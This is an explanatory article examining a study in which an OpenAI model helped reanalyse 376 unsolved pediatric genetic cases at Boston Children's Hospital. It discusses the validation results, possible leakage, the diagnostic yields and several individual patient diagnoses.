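"Minimal expert input" is a fair description of the search but a misleading one of the whole process. Nobody had to guide the model from one paper to the next, and the team could reuse the prompt once it was finished. But two of the hospital's most experienced gene hunters helped design that prompt, and people decided which suggestions were worth testing. If the model named two to six candidates in every case, as Beggs's description implies, the reviewers had roughly 750 to 2,250 variants to consider. They could presumably dismiss some of these quickly, but the team did not measure how long the reviewing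 took.

OpenAI has its own reason to stress the experts' role, since it says the study is not evidence that anyone should use its models to diagnose disease. But the hospital's researchers describe the work in much the same way. Catherine Brownstein told ABC News that a person has to review everything the AI does. She also said the team could now spend its time reviewing data instead of "going down rabbit holes". Harvard Medical School's *AI Model Could Help With Difficult Pediatric Genetic Diagnosis* calls the model an "evidence-sifting assistant", which is closer to what it did than either of the other descriptions.

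The preparation may be the easiest part to reduce. Shringarpure told the panel he would like a future model to take a patient's entire medical record and full genome file, without experts curating either one first. The team has not tested whether any model can do that.

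## How well did the method do on cases whose answer was already known?

Before asking reviewers to examine unsolved cases, the team ran the method on patients who already had a genetic diagnosis. OpenAI reports results for three sets of these patients, 123 in all. The model named the right gene in most cases. But the team had used the same cases to develop its prompt, so the results probably overstate how well the method would do on new ones.

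| Set | What counted as a success | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rare conditions | Correct gene and variant in both of two runs | 48 of 51 (94%) | 84–98% |
| Neuromuscular diseases | Correct diagnosis in both of two runs | 45 of 57 (79%) | 67–88% |
| Long-read genomes | Correct gene | 15 of 15 (100%) | 80–100% |
| Long-read genomes | Both disease-causing copies of the gene | 12 of 15 (80%) | 55–93% |

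The last column, calculated from the counts alone, gives the approximate range of true success rates that would fit a result from so few cases.

The model did worse on the neuromuscular cases, perhaps because the patients have similar symptoms. Many of these diseases begin with weakness and delayed movement, and many genes can cause them. *Long-read genome sequencing enhances diagnostics of pediatric neurological disorders* (Ek, Kvarnung and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 1,035 genes for children with suspected neuromuscular disease. In a mixed set of diseases, an unusual combination of symptoms may point to the gene more directly.

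More than half of the 376 unsolved cases were sudden unexplained deaths in childhood, and OpenAI doesn't separately report how the method did on solved cases of that kind. A child who seemed healthy until the day of death may have had few symptoms to match with a gene, so even the 79% may be too high for those cases.

### Why the model had to be right twice

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different ones. Web searching adds to the variation, because a slightly different query can turn up a different paper and lead to a different gene. One correct answer might therefore be luck, and counting only the cases that the model got right in both runs makes lucky answers much less likely to be included.

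Under this rule, the reported figures may also understate how often a single run was right. Twelve neuromuscular cases failed the test. The share of single runs that were correct was 79% if the model was wrong both times in all 12 cases, and 89% if it was right once in each. For the mixed set, the same reasoning gives a range of 94–97%. A second run adds only minutes.

Repeating a run doesn't help when something in the packet misleads the model both times. If a false variant in the table looks real and fits the symptoms, the model may choose it in both runs, so two matching answers are weaker evidence than the same answer from two independent experts.

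### The long-read genomes

Standard sequencing machines read DNA in fragments of about 150 bases. Long-read machines read thousands of bases at a time, sometimes far more. In the Manton Center's long-read work, Brownstein and colleagues report median read lengths of 15,000 to 18,000 bases.

Long reads make large deletions and repeated stretches easier to detect. They also help with recessive diseases, because one long read can cover two variants in a gene and show whether they are on the same copy of the gene or different ones. Short reads usually can't show this alone, as *Genetic Testing in Inherited Retinal Disease* explains, so laboratories often have to test the parents too.

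Ek and colleagues tested 100 children with both methods. Both found the same 29 diagnoses, but the long reads added useful detail in 13 cases. One child had two variants in *SGCA*, a gene linked to a recessive form of muscular dystrophy. The long reads showed that each copy of the gene carried one variant, which helped upgrade the variants to "likely pathogenic". Tests on the parents later confirmed that the variants were on different copies.

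In the Boston study's 15 long-read cases, the model always named the right gene but identified both disease-causing copies in only 12. In the other three, it apparently missed at least one variant, unless one damaged copy was enough to cause the disease. Naming the gene is still useful because a specialist then knows where to look for the second variant. But if all 15 diseases were recessive, 12 of 15 is the fairer measure of how often the model found the full explanation, and it is close to the neuromuscular result. OpenAI does not mention a two-run rule for this set.

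### The case the experts had wrong

Catherine Brownstein has described a smaller set of 20 solved cases, of which the model eventually got 19 right. She told the OpenAI panel that the team then re-examined the remaining case and found that the patient had two genetic conditions. The model had caught both, while the experts had been looking at only one variant. "We were wrong," she told Spichak, who counts the final result as 20 out of 20. She told the panel that this was how the team knew the model was ready.

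Neither account makes clear whether the 20 cases were an early batch from the 51 mixed cases or a separate set, so they can't safely be added to the 123. She also didn't say whether the model had to be right twice.

In the twentieth case, the team could not have adjusted the prompt to produce the second diagnosis, because nobody on the team knew about it. This is some evidence that the model can find things experts overlook, though it comes from only one patient.

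The story also shows that the "known" answers were not always complete. Some of the 15 failures in the mixed and neuromuscular sets could also be the experts' mistakes. But checking only the cases where the model and the experts disagree can raise the model's score but not lower it, because a case where both made the same mistake would still count as correct.

### What the confidence scores mean

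The model's confidence scores were clearly higher, on average, when it was right. OpenAI reports a "mean minimum score" of 85.6 for cases the model consistently got right and 42.1 for "incorrect or unknown" calls. "Minimum" presumably refers to the lower score from the two runs, so a case that scored 92 and then 81 would count as 81.

As OpenAI points out, this doesn't make the scores probabilities. They would be calibrated as probabilities if, for example, about 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 80 were correct. Two averages aren't enough to check this, so the team would have to group the answers by score and count how many in each group were correct.

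The averages can also hide confident errors, which are the most troublesome kind. Suppose 15 cases failed, five with a score of 85 and ten with a score of 20. Their average would be about 42, which is close to the reported figure, but a third of the wrong answers would look as convincing as the right ones. If "unknown" means that the model named no cause, those cases probably had low scores and pulled the average down further.

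Even scores calibrated on solved cases would be misleading on unsolved ones, because correct answers are much rarer there. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the model's correct answers and 10% of its wrong answers score at least 80. The table applies these rates to 1,000 solved cases, using the 86% success rate of the mixed and neuromuscular sets combined, and to 1,000 unsolved cases, of which 5% have a correct answer, roughly the share that ended in a diagnosis.

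| | 1,000 solved cases | 1,000 unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 860 | 50 |
| Correct answers scoring at least 80 | 688 | 40 |
| Wrong answers scoring at least 80 | 14 | 95 |
| Share of high-scoring answers that are correct | 98% | 30% |

The model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns. But a reviewer who learned to trust high scores on the solved cases would be wrong to trust most of the high scores on the unsolved ones. The scores could still help her decide which reports to read first.

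### Practicing on the test

When researchers adjust a method to fit particular cases, its score on those cases tends to be too high. They usually guard against this by setting some cases aside and testing on them only once, after the method is final. OpenAI doesn't describe setting any cases aside this way, and it says the evaluations on all three sets "aided in prompt development".

This probably inflated the results only modestly. A prompt of about a page can't contain the answers to 123 cases, and the warning about sequencing depth is good advice for any genome. But some of the warnings may have suited these patients better than they would suit others. The team also moved on when the results looked good, so luck likely improved those results a little. With 57 cases, one more success adds almost two percentage points.

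The solved cases were good enough for deciding whether the model's output was worth an analyst's time, but they are much less useful for predicting how often the model will be right about a new patient.

### Could the model look up the answers?

Suppose the invented girl with the damaged gene Q had been one of the 11 children in the 2024 paper. The model would find a child in the paper with exactly her symptoms and variant, and name gene Q. The answer would be correct, but it would come from a description of the girl herself. Researchers call this leakage because the material available to the model contains the answer to the test question.

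Leakage was possible here in at least two ways, the first of which was through ClinVar. The variant table included each variant's ClinVar class, and the laboratory that originally solved a case may have submitted the variant as pathogenic. Most ClinVar entries have only one submitting laboratory, so an entry for a very rare variant could easily come from the patient's own test. The model would then receive a table with the correct row already labeled as disease-causing. It would still have to rule out other pathogenic variants, such as one in a recessive gene whose other copy works, but this is much easier than starting without a label.

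The second was through published papers. Rare-disease researchers, including those at the Manton Center, often publish the cases they solve. The paper by Brownstein and colleagues gives the ages, symptoms, family histories and exact variants of several patients. It came out too late to have helped the model much in this study, but it notes that the team had already published an account of one of those patients, a 20-year-old man with a muscle disease. Removing names from the packets would not prevent the model from matching a patient to a published case. A model that searches the web can also find papers that appeared after its training ended.

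Information counts as leakage only if it comes from the test patient's own diagnosis. If ClinVar lists a variant as pathogenic because an unrelated child had it, the model should use that entry, as a good analyst would.

The team could have measured the effect by rerunning the solved cases without the ClinVar column, or by comparing results for published and unpublished patients. OpenAI reports neither test. It also gives no result for a simpler method on the same cases, such as picking the ClinVar-pathogenic variant that best fits the symptoms. If that method solved 45 of the 51 mixed cases, the model's 48 would be much less impressive. When an audience member at the panel asked how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from having the right data, Shringarpure said the curated data were "definitely important" and that he didn't remember whether the team had tested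 other models.

### A solved case always has an answer

Experts had already found a genetic cause for every patient in the solved sets, and presumably the table given to the model included at least part of that cause. The test therefore measured how well the model picked the right variant from a list that contained it. For many unsolved patients, the table may not contain the right answer. The model should then name no variant, and the solved cases could not show how often it would do that.

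The 376 unsolved cases were almost certainly harder than the solved ones, because experts had already tried and failed to solve them, so the model probably found less than 86% of the answers that existed among them. At a rate of 86%, its 18 diagnoses would imply that about 21 of the cases had an answer to find and that it missed only three. The true number of missed diagnoses could be much higher.

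A better test, which OpenAI does not describe, would be to delete the disease-causing variant from a solved patient's table and run the case again. A reliable model should then report no convincing cause, or at least give its best guess a low score. If it named another gene with a score of 85, reviewers should expect many false leads among the unsolved cases.

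## How many new diagnoses were there, and how should they be counted?

The study produced 18 diagnoses in 376 cases, a yield of 4.8%. Someone outside the research team had already made seven of them, so 11 (2.9%) were new to everyone. The yield varied widely among the four groups of patients, according to the paper's abstract.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
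| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics (SUDP) | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% |
| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9–7.5% |

Neurodevelopmental conditions, such as intellectual disability and autism, affect how the brain develops. SUDP is the sudden death of a child for which the initial investigation finds no explanation. Early psychosis means hallucinations, delusions or similar symptoms that begin in childhood or adolescence.

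The team decided what would count as a diagnosis before it began, so it could not relax the standard later to raise the count.

### How precise the yields are

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. For early psychosis, the study estimates from only 15 patients what share of a much larger group of similar patients the method would diagnose. The interval for that share runs from 1.7% to 40.5%. If the true share were 1.7%, a group of 15 would produce two or more diagnoses about one time in 40, and if it were 40.5%, the group would produce two or fewer about one time in 40.

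The psychosis interval is so wide because the group has only 15 patients. One diagnosis fewer would have made the yield 6.7%, and one more would have made it 20%. The group has the highest yield in the table, but this is very weak evidence that the method works best for psychosis.

The intervals for the neurodevelopmental and neuromuscular groups also overlap a lot, so the gap between 10.0% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference is between the SUDP group and the neurodevelopmental group, whose intervals don't overlap.

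These intervals cover only the chance variation expected if the patients were a random sample of some larger population. But the patients came from a specialist research hospital, and another hospital's yield could fall outside the intervals just because its patients are different.

### Why some groups had more diagnoses than others

Because the method looks for single-gene causes, a group's yield depends on how many of its patients have a single-gene disease and how many of those diseases earlier tests have already found.

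Single-gene causes are common in neurodevelopmental conditions. In *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders*, a study of 1,577 patients, exome sequencing gave a diagnosis to 42% of those with a neurodevelopmental disorder and 22% of the others. The Boston patients were still undiagnosed after this kind of testing, but many of them plausibly still had an undiscovered single-gene cause.

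Many muscle diseases also have a single-gene cause, and a first test often finds it. *Skipping the Biopsy* used exome sequencing as the first test for children with muscle disorders, and only 13 patients (27.7%) remained undiagnosed. When a first test solves that many cases, the remaining patients probably include many whose variant is hard to detect or who have no single-gene disease. That leaves fewer diagnoses for a reanalysis to find, even though the disease is usually genetic.

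Psychosis is more complicated because many cases probably result from a combination of genetic and other risks. Schizophrenia that begins before age 13 affects about one child in 10,000. *Paving the way for integrating genetic testing into clinical care* (Fernandez, Auby and colleagues, 2026) reports that these patients have substantially higher rates of pathogenic variants than people who develop schizophrenia as adults. Hojlo, Ghebrelul and colleagues studied 34 patients at Boston Children's who had enrolled through the Manton Center in *Children with Early-Onset Psychosis Have Increased Burden of Rare GRIN2A Variants* (2023). Beggs and Catherine Brownstein were co-authors, and some of the 34 may also be among the 15 in the newer study.

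Seven of the 34 had a rare variant in *GRIN2A*, a gene involved in signaling between brain cells, but none of the 34 people in the first comparison group did. Under the ACMG rules, six of the seven variants were classified as benign and the other as uncertain. Hojlo and colleagues point out that the rules were not made for variants that only slightly raise the risk of a common disease. Such a variant might help explain a child's illness, but the new study would not count it as a diagnosis.

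The SUDP group is different because children usually enter such research after an unexplained death, whether or not anything suggested a genetic disease. The New York University registry behind *De novo mutations in childhood cases of sudden unexplained death* takes referrals from medical examiners, coroners, doctors and parents. If the Boston children were enrolled similarly, many may have died of something other than a single-gene disease.

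New discoveries may also have helped less in this group. Inherited heart disorders are one of the suspected causes of sudden death in children, and in the study of 1,577 patients, recently identified disease genes and strong candidate genes added diagnoses in every category except cardiovascular disease.

### How the SUDP cases lower the total

The 200 SUDP cases made up 53% of the study but produced only two of the 18 diagnoses. The other three groups had 16 diagnoses in 176 cases, a yield of 9.1% (95% confidence interval about 5–14%).

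The total therefore depends as much on the mix of patients as on the method. If the team had studied 200 neurodevelopmental cases and 100 SUDP cases instead of the reverse, with the same model, prompt and yield in each group, it would have made 27 diagnoses in 376 cases, or 7.2%.

The 9.1% yield shouldn't replace 4.8% as the overall result, because the team chose to include the SUDP cases. Dropping a group after seeing its low yield would make the method look better than it is. But the separate yields are more useful than the 4.8% to a clinic whose patients are living children with clear symptoms, or to a team that investigates sudden deaths.

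### The seven diagnoses that someone had already made

The researchers call these seven findings rediscoveries because the diagnoses existed elsewhere but not in the records they reviewed. For example, a family might have joined the research in 2015 and got a diagnosis from another clinic in 2021 without anyone telling the Manton Center.

The abstract doesn't make clear whether these seven are among the 18. It describes the 18 as "new local diagnoses" and lists the rediscoveries as a secondary output, so a reader could add them to the 18 and get 25. OpenAI states that seven of the 18 were rediscoveries. This is very probably right, since the paper's first author works at OpenAI and the company had no reason to understate its own result. "Local" also fits diagnoses that were new to the Boston team but not to everyone.

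On that reading, the yield of entirely new diagnoses is 11 of 376, or 2.9% (interval about 1.5–5.2%). Removing the seven cases from the total too, because they weren't really unsolved, barely changes the yield (11 of 369, or 3.0%). The Manton Center is therefore wrong to say on its website that all 18 diagnoses "had previously gone unrecognized".

Each group's yield can't be corrected in the same way, because OpenAI doesn't report which groups the seven came from. If all seven were neurodevelopmental cases, that group would have had three entirely new diagnoses instead of ten in its 100 cases.

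A rediscovery changes little for a family that already knew the diagnosis, but it matters much more if the earlier result never reached the family or the child's current doctors. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the seven families already knew. A rediscovery also lets the research team close a case that might otherwise have taken more of its experts' time.

Rediscoveries are also useful evidence about the model, because the team didn't know the answers when it wrote the prompt or ran the cases, and someone else had independently reached the same conclusion. In that respect, they are a better test than the solved cases, which the team had used to improve its instructions. But leakage through ClinVar may weaken this evidence too, since OpenAI notes that in several cases public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

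The team could estimate the share of diagnoses the model finds much better than the solved cases allow by asking all 376 families whether anyone had given them a diagnosis since they enrolled. If 14 families had one and the model had found seven of them, that would suggest it finds about half of the answers that exist in cases like these. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check, so the 358 cases without an answer could still include outside diagnoses that the model missed.

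### Why these cases had become solvable

Catherine Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that the model sometimes identified a known pathogenic variant in a gene that nobody had linked to the patient's symptoms when the center first received the case. With the newer research, she said, the diagnosis was "a no-brainer". Such diagnoses depended mainly on that research, so any competent analyst who reopened the file might have found them.

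A second reason is that laboratories had already listed the variant as pathogenic. The listing may have appeared after the team's last review, or the team may have overlooked it. Ordinary software could catch many of these listings by regularly comparing stored variants with ClinVar. It would also flag many harmless findings, such as a single damaged copy of a recessive gene, so someone would still have to check which findings could explain the patient's condition.

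In the seven rediscoveries, the missing information was in another institution's records. Better record-sharing, or a phone call to the family, could have closed these cases without new analysis.

A few findings required a new inference. In one early psychosis case, the model suggested that a large piece of chromosome 22 was missing, based on a run of poor-quality readings in that region and the child's symptoms. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. A database search could not have found it because the variant table had no entry for it.

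A case can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose the invented girl with the damaged gene Q had moved away, and another hospital had diagnosed her after the 2024 paper and submitted her variant to ClinVar. Her case would have become solvable because of a new gene link, a database entry and an outside record.

OpenAI gives a number only for the rediscoveries, so we can't sort the other 11 diagnoses by cause, and it's hard to judge how many of the diagnoses depended on a language model. The chromosome 22 case is good evidence that the model can do something a routine database check can't. Many of the other diagnoses may show only that the hospital had a backlog and that the model could work through it quickly.

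### Who the "18 children" were

Some news reports gave the 18 diagnoses without the total of 376 cases. Anthony wrote for ABC News that researchers had used the model to review the genetic data of 18 pediatric patients, which sounds as if it solved every case it was given. *The Independent* described 18 children with illnesses so rare that doctors were stumped. When Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, a member of the online health forum HIFA, asked for the full citation, a moderator found the abstract and wrote that "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18", complaining that the newspaper had left out the total.

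Calling the patients "children" is also only partly accurate. Anthony notes that many of the 18 are now adults. One of them, Kyra, developed muscle weakness at nine and learned her diagnosis about a week before she turned 28. The 34 psychosis patients that Hojlo and colleagues studied first showed symptoms at an average age of nine or ten, but were 20 on average at the time of the study.

This is normal for a research center that keeps cases open for decades. Catherine Brownstein told the panel that the Manton Center once found the cause of a disease affecting three generations of a family, and that one of the people who finally got an answer was 91. The hospital calls all 376 cases "pediatric", which probably refers to when the illness began or the kind of hospital that enrolled the patients, not their age at diagnosis.

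Two of the 18 patients were children who had died suddenly. Only their families could receive the diagnoses, so at most 16 patients could have learned the cause of their own illness.

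## What was found in particular patients, and what did it change for them?

OpenAI and ABC News name only one of the 18 patients, Kyra, in their accounts of the study. For several others, OpenAI gives the genes and a few symptoms but doesn't report what happened to the patients afterward. OpenAI also describes a possible cause of vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their color, but this finding is not one of the 18 diagnoses.

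### Kyra's muscle disease

Kyra's mother noticed the first sign in karate class, when her nine-year-old daughter could no longer get as low in her stances. Kyra was also slowing down at soccer practice and staying on her toes when she walked and ran. Her pediatrician could not find the cause and sent her to a specialist. By 13 she needed a wheelchair and a ventilator. Her condition has since leveled off, according to OpenAI, but nearly 20 years of tests and treatments produced no diagnosis.

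The reanalysis identified a frameshift variant in the gene *HSPB8*, and her doctors diagnosed a myofibrillar myopathy. A myopathy is a disease of the muscle itself, and myofibrils are the threads that contract inside a muscle fiber. According to *Simply Stated*, an explainer from the Muscular Dystrophy Association (Gurunathan, 2026), the damage begins at the Z-discs, which help keep the fiber intact as it contracts. The myofibrils then break down and proteins build up in clumps. Doctors number the types by gene, and the *HSPB8* type is MFM13.

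The HSPB8 protein helps clear damaged proteins from muscle cells. It recognizes proteins that have lost their shape, and its partner proteins mark them and send them to the parts of the cell that digest waste. But geneticists first knew the *HSPB8* gene for its role in nerve disease. In 2004, researchers linked it to inherited disorders of the nerves that control the muscles, according to *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025). Most patients with these *HSPB8* nerve disorders have a variant that swaps one of the protein's building blocks for another, and their weakness usually starts in the feet.

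A frameshift usually leaves the cell without a working protein from that copy of the gene, as with the invented gene Q, but the frameshifts behind MFM13 have a different effect. The known MFM13 variants all fall near the end of *HSPB8*, according to *Molecular, cellular, and clinical aspects of myofibrillar myopathy*. The shift makes the cell read past the normal stop signal, so the protein is mostly normal but has the wrong tail, which extends about 19 or 49 building blocks past the usual end.

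Researchers disagree about how this causes disease. In cell experiments, the altered protein clumps together and traps its partner proteins, which blocks the cleaning system. Mice without *HSPB8* move about as well as normal mice, which also suggests that the harm comes from a toxic protein rather than a shortage. But the review *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders* reports that muscle from some patients contained 40–60% less of the protein than normal and no sign of the long version. A treatment should reduce the altered protein if it is toxic, or add more of the normal protein if the problem is a shortage.

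The question also affects how a laboratory classifies a variant like Kyra's, because the ACMG/AMP rules count a frameshift as very strong evidence only when loss of the protein causes the disease. In *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy*, Tedesco, Peric and colleagues (2025) counted three new variants as very strong evidence even though their experiments suggested that the altered protein is toxic. Without that evidence, a confirmed de novo variant that is absent from population databases would still be classified as likely pathogenic, which was enough for a diagnosis in the Boston study.

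### Why nobody had recognized it

Researchers first described the muscle disease in 2016, when Kyra was about 18. A laboratory could have read the variant before then, but nobody would have known what it meant.

Even after 2016, Kyra didn't fit the usual description. GARD's *Myopathy, myofibrillar, 13, with rimmed vacuoles*, an entry from the US government's information center on rare diseases, gives a typical onset between the ages of 10 and 29 and no effect on the breathing or heart muscles. Kyra's weakness began at nine, and she needed a ventilator four years later. The entry is inconsistent about breathing, since its list of symptoms includes breathing failure in 30–79% of patients. Zhou and colleagues put the share with impaired breathing at about a third.

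Reports of a more severe early form are recent. The three variants that Tedesco and colleagues described in 2025 all produce the longer tail. One patient, a British woman, had a thickened heart muscle by age four. A Serbian man fell ill in his teens and died in his 30s after severe heart failure. The third, an American man, had trouble running from early childhood. Two large gene-panel tests found six variants of uncertain significance, but he learned the cause only after a laboratory sequenced his genome along with those of his affected mother and unaffected father.

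In the published cases, everyone with the longer tail fell ill in childhood or adolescence, and nobody with the shorter tail fell ill before 19. Kyra would fit the first group, but that group includes only four families, and OpenAI doesn't give her exact variant. OpenAI suggests that her case may widen the range of disorders linked to *HSPB8*. Her type of muscle disease was already known, so her case probably adds evidence of how early and how severely it can begin.

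Very few patients are known, and sources differ on the number. Anthony, citing the charity Cure MFM13, reports that doctors have published only 60 cases of myofibrillar myopathy. In their review, Zhou and colleagues, four of whom are affiliated with that charity, count at least 24 affected people in 11 families with *HSPB8* frameshifts. The figure of 60 presumably covers only type 13, since myofibrillar myopathy has 13 numbered types, and it may include patients the review left out.

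### What the diagnosis gave Kyra

"I just didn't expect to get an answer in my lifetime," Kyra told ABC News. She said her family now had clarity and closure, and that it was nice at least to have a name for the disease. She has also made contact with other people who have it.

The diagnosis has not given Kyra a cure, because no approved treatment acts on the cause of any myofibrillar myopathy. Doctors can only monitor the disease and treat its symptoms, but knowing the gene may improve that monitoring. Rashed and colleagues recommend regular breathing checks and heart screening for *HSPB8* patients, and the deaths and heart disease in the early-onset cases make heart screening more urgent. Kyra's doctors already knew about her breathing, but they may have had less reason to watch her heart. Neither OpenAI nor ABC News mentions any change to her care.

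She can also now join research on her disease. Cure MFM13 runs a worldwide patient registry, according to Rare Revolution Magazine. *Characterization of the frameshift c.515dupC knock-in mouse model* (Shmara, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes mice bred with one of the known frameshifts and used to test trehalose, a sugar that stimulates the cell's cleaning system. A treatment for patients is probably years away.

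Kyra thinks AI can be very useful to researchers on cases as complicated as hers, but she urged caution. She said that patients with a life-changing illness want "that human touch" and to feel that people listen to them. A genetic counselor from the Manton Center called her with the result.

### A missing piece of chromosome 22

The child with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems. The model flagged a possible missing piece of chromosome 22, in a region called 22q11.2. Losing this region causes DiGeorge syndrome, which can produce all four kinds of problem and greatly raises the risk of schizophrenia.

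The model's clue in the data was a run of low-quality readings. A table of small variants can contain such traces of a deletion that it doesn't list, for the following reasons:

1. A sequencing machine reads fragments from both copies of a chromosome. At a depth of 40 reads, about 20 come from each copy.
2. If one copy lacks a stretch of DNA, only the other supplies fragments there, and the depth falls to about 20.
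3. All the remaining reads agree, because they come from a single copy. Software that expects two copies records two identical ones.
4. The result can then conflict with the parents' DNA, because the child seems to have inherited nothing from one of them.
5. With fewer reads and impossible patterns of inheritance, the software gives the readings lower quality scores.

In the invented example below, the child is missing this stretch of the chromosome inherited from the mother. The letters are the bases on each person's two copies, with the number of reads in brackets.

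| Position | Mother | Father | What the child should have | What the software records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A (41) | G, G (38) | A, G | G, G (19) |
| 2 | C, C (39) | C, T (42) | C, C or C, T | T, T (21) |
| 3 | T, T (40) | A, A (40) | T, A | A, A (18) |

At position 1, the mother can only pass on an A, but the child has no A. One such conflict could easily be a machine error, so an analyst would normally discard it. If the same parent's contribution is missing at many positions in a row, a deletion is much more likely.

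OpenAI mentions only the low-quality readings, so the model may not have seen the other traces. The team's filters had also removed most of the harmless variants, which would have left gaps in the pattern. Low-quality readings alone are weak evidence of a deletion, because the 22q11.2 region lies between long blocks of nearly identical DNA. Short fragments from such blocks are hard to place, so readings there can be poor in healthy people too. The child's symptoms made the deletion a much better explanation than bad data.

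Genome sequencing later confirmed the deletion, so it is probably one of the two diagnoses in the psychosis group, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

The inference was clever, but standard tests can find the same deletion. A chromosomal microarray measures how much DNA a person has at many points along each chromosome. The case report *Hemizygous contiguous gene deletion within Xq28* describes a boy in whom this test found a deletion of just 130,000 bases, much smaller than the usual 22q11.2 deletion of about 3 million. OpenAI doesn't report whether the child in the study had a microarray. If not, a doctor who recognized the combination of symptoms could have ordered one. The model recognized that combination when the people reviewing the data had not.

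The diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome can change the child's care more than most of the other diagnoses could, because the syndrome is common enough for doctors to have guidelines on it. They can check for problems that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as low calcium, which can cause seizures.

### Patients with variants in two genes

OpenAI describes two patients for whom the model proposed two genes instead of one.

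In one patient, variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* helped to explain the muscle and developmental symptoms. Damage to both copies of *LAMA2* causes a muscular dystrophy, and damage to one copy of *FOXP1* can cause intellectual disability with severe speech problems. The patient therefore probably has two separate diseases. An analyst who found only the *LAMA2* variants might have stopped looking and treated the developmental problems as an unusual feature of the muscle disease.

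The other patient had variants in *TTN* and *SRPK3* that cause a muscle disease only when they occur together. Geneticists call this digenic inheritance, and very few examples are known in muscle disease. Töpf, Cox and colleagues discovered this one almost by accident and reported it in *Digenic inheritance involving a muscle-specific protein kinase and the giant titin protein* (2024).

The researchers began with *SRPK3* alone. The gene is on the X chromosome, and males have only one, so a single damaged copy could make a boy ill. They gathered 33 patients from 25 families, all with muscle weakness and a damaging *SRPK3* variant. But nine healthy male relatives had the same variants, so the variants could not be the whole cause.

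In two families, some members had an enlarged, weakened heart caused by a variant in *TTN*, the gene for titin, a huge protein that helps build the contracting units of muscle. Only family members with both the *TTN* and *SRPK3* variants had the muscle disease. This led the researchers to check the other families, and they found a *TTN* variant in the first patient of every one.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In 21 of the 25 families, the *TTN* variant cuts the protein short. About 1% of the general population has a variant like that, so none or perhaps one would be expected by chance among 25 families. Among 76,702 men without the disease, the researchers found six with a variant that cuts the *SRPK3* protein short, but none of the six had a *TTN* variant of that kind.

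They also tested the idea in zebrafish. Fish with one damaged copy of the titin gene looked normal, and fish without working *srpk3* had only slight muscle defects. Fish with both mutations had badly disordered muscle and did not survive to adulthood. This is probably because *SRPK3* helps control how cells process the instructions for titin, and without it, the one good copy of *TTN* may not yield enough full-length protein.

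This combination is easy to miss because each variant looks harmless alone. Many healthy people have one damaged copy of *TTN*, and an *SRPK3* variant looks like a poor candidate when it is inherited from a healthy mother and perhaps shared with a healthy brother. An analyst would have to know about the combination to reconsider either variant.

Alan Beggs could have known about the discovery, since he and Casie Genetti, another researcher at the Manton Center, co-authored the 2024 paper. Yet the center still had a patient with this disease among its unsolved cases. Most likely, nobody had reopened the file since the discovery, or the reviewer hadn't thought to look for a pair of genes.

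Weakness began in childhood or earlier in 30 of the 33 patients and usually progressed slowly. All but four could still walk when doctors last examined them, at an average age of 32. Fourteen had breathing problems, and four of those needed a ventilator at night. A family with this diagnosis can therefore expect a milder course than Kyra's.

It isn't clear whether either two-gene case is among the 18 diagnoses. The ACMG/AMP rules classify one variant at a time, so they are hard to apply to two variants that cause disease only together.

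### CDK13 and the problem of partial matches

Another patient in the neuromuscular group had a damaging variant in *CDK13*. The best-known disorder linked to this gene causes intellectual disability, distinctive facial features and, often, heart defects. OpenAI reports that the patient's illness didn't perfectly match this disorder, which may mean the disorder takes more forms than doctors have recognized.

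Geneticists call this phenotypic expansion. It is common with newly described diseases because the first patients reported tend to have the clearest or most severe symptoms. Low muscle tone is a known feature of the *CDK13* disorder, so some patients may well see a muscle specialist first.

But a partial match can also mean that the variant explains only part of the illness. Catherine Brownstein warned the OpenAI panel that an analyst who finds one plausible variant may assume the gene's disease is broader than people thought, when "there's actually a second thing going on." The patient with *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* variants shows how that can happen.

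More patients would help decide between the two explanations. If several unrelated people with damaging *CDK13* variants had the same muscle symptoms and no other genetic cause, the case for a broader disorder would be strong. OpenAI gives evidence from only one patient and says the idea needs more cases and laboratory work.

### A possible cause of vitiligo

The most speculative finding concerns one of the center's oldest cases, which Catherine Brownstein recalled as around number 151. The team had examined it several times. The patient has vitiligo, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and a heart defect in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are swapped. OpenAI lists the case in the neurodevelopmental group.

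The model proposed *S1PR1* as a candidate gene. "I was like, 'What? No,'" Brownstein told the OpenAI panel. But the report cited a paper from around 2000, which the model had found on page 30 of its search results, that recommended taking *S1PR1* seriously as a factor in vitiligo. It also cited several other papers that explained the biology. Brownstein told Spichak that the result had left her speechless.

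*S1PR1* carries the instructions for a receptor, a protein on the cell surface that responds to a signal from outside, in this case a fatty molecule called S1P. According to the review *Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Signaling at the Skin Barrier Interface*, S1P has five receptors and influences the growth of blood vessels, the movement of immune cells and several functions of the skin.

The patient's variant removes 11 amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the receptor. Three DNA bases encode each amino acid, so the gene has lost 33 bases. Because that is a multiple of three, the cell still reads the remaining bases in the correct groups of three (there is no frameshift), and the rest of the receptor stays the same. The receptor may still work, depending on what the missing piece did.

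The model proposed that the change harms the skin in two ways:

- The altered receptor sends abnormal signals that reduce the production of pigment.
- Immune cells that should move on instead stay in the skin, where they can attack the cells that make pigment.

The review *Lipidome Complexity in Physiological and Pathological Skin Pigmentation* partly supports this hypothesis. It reports that S1P reduces pigment production, but the pathway it describes runs through S1P receptor 3, not S1PR1. The first part of the mechanism would need separate evidence that S1PR1 has a similar effect.

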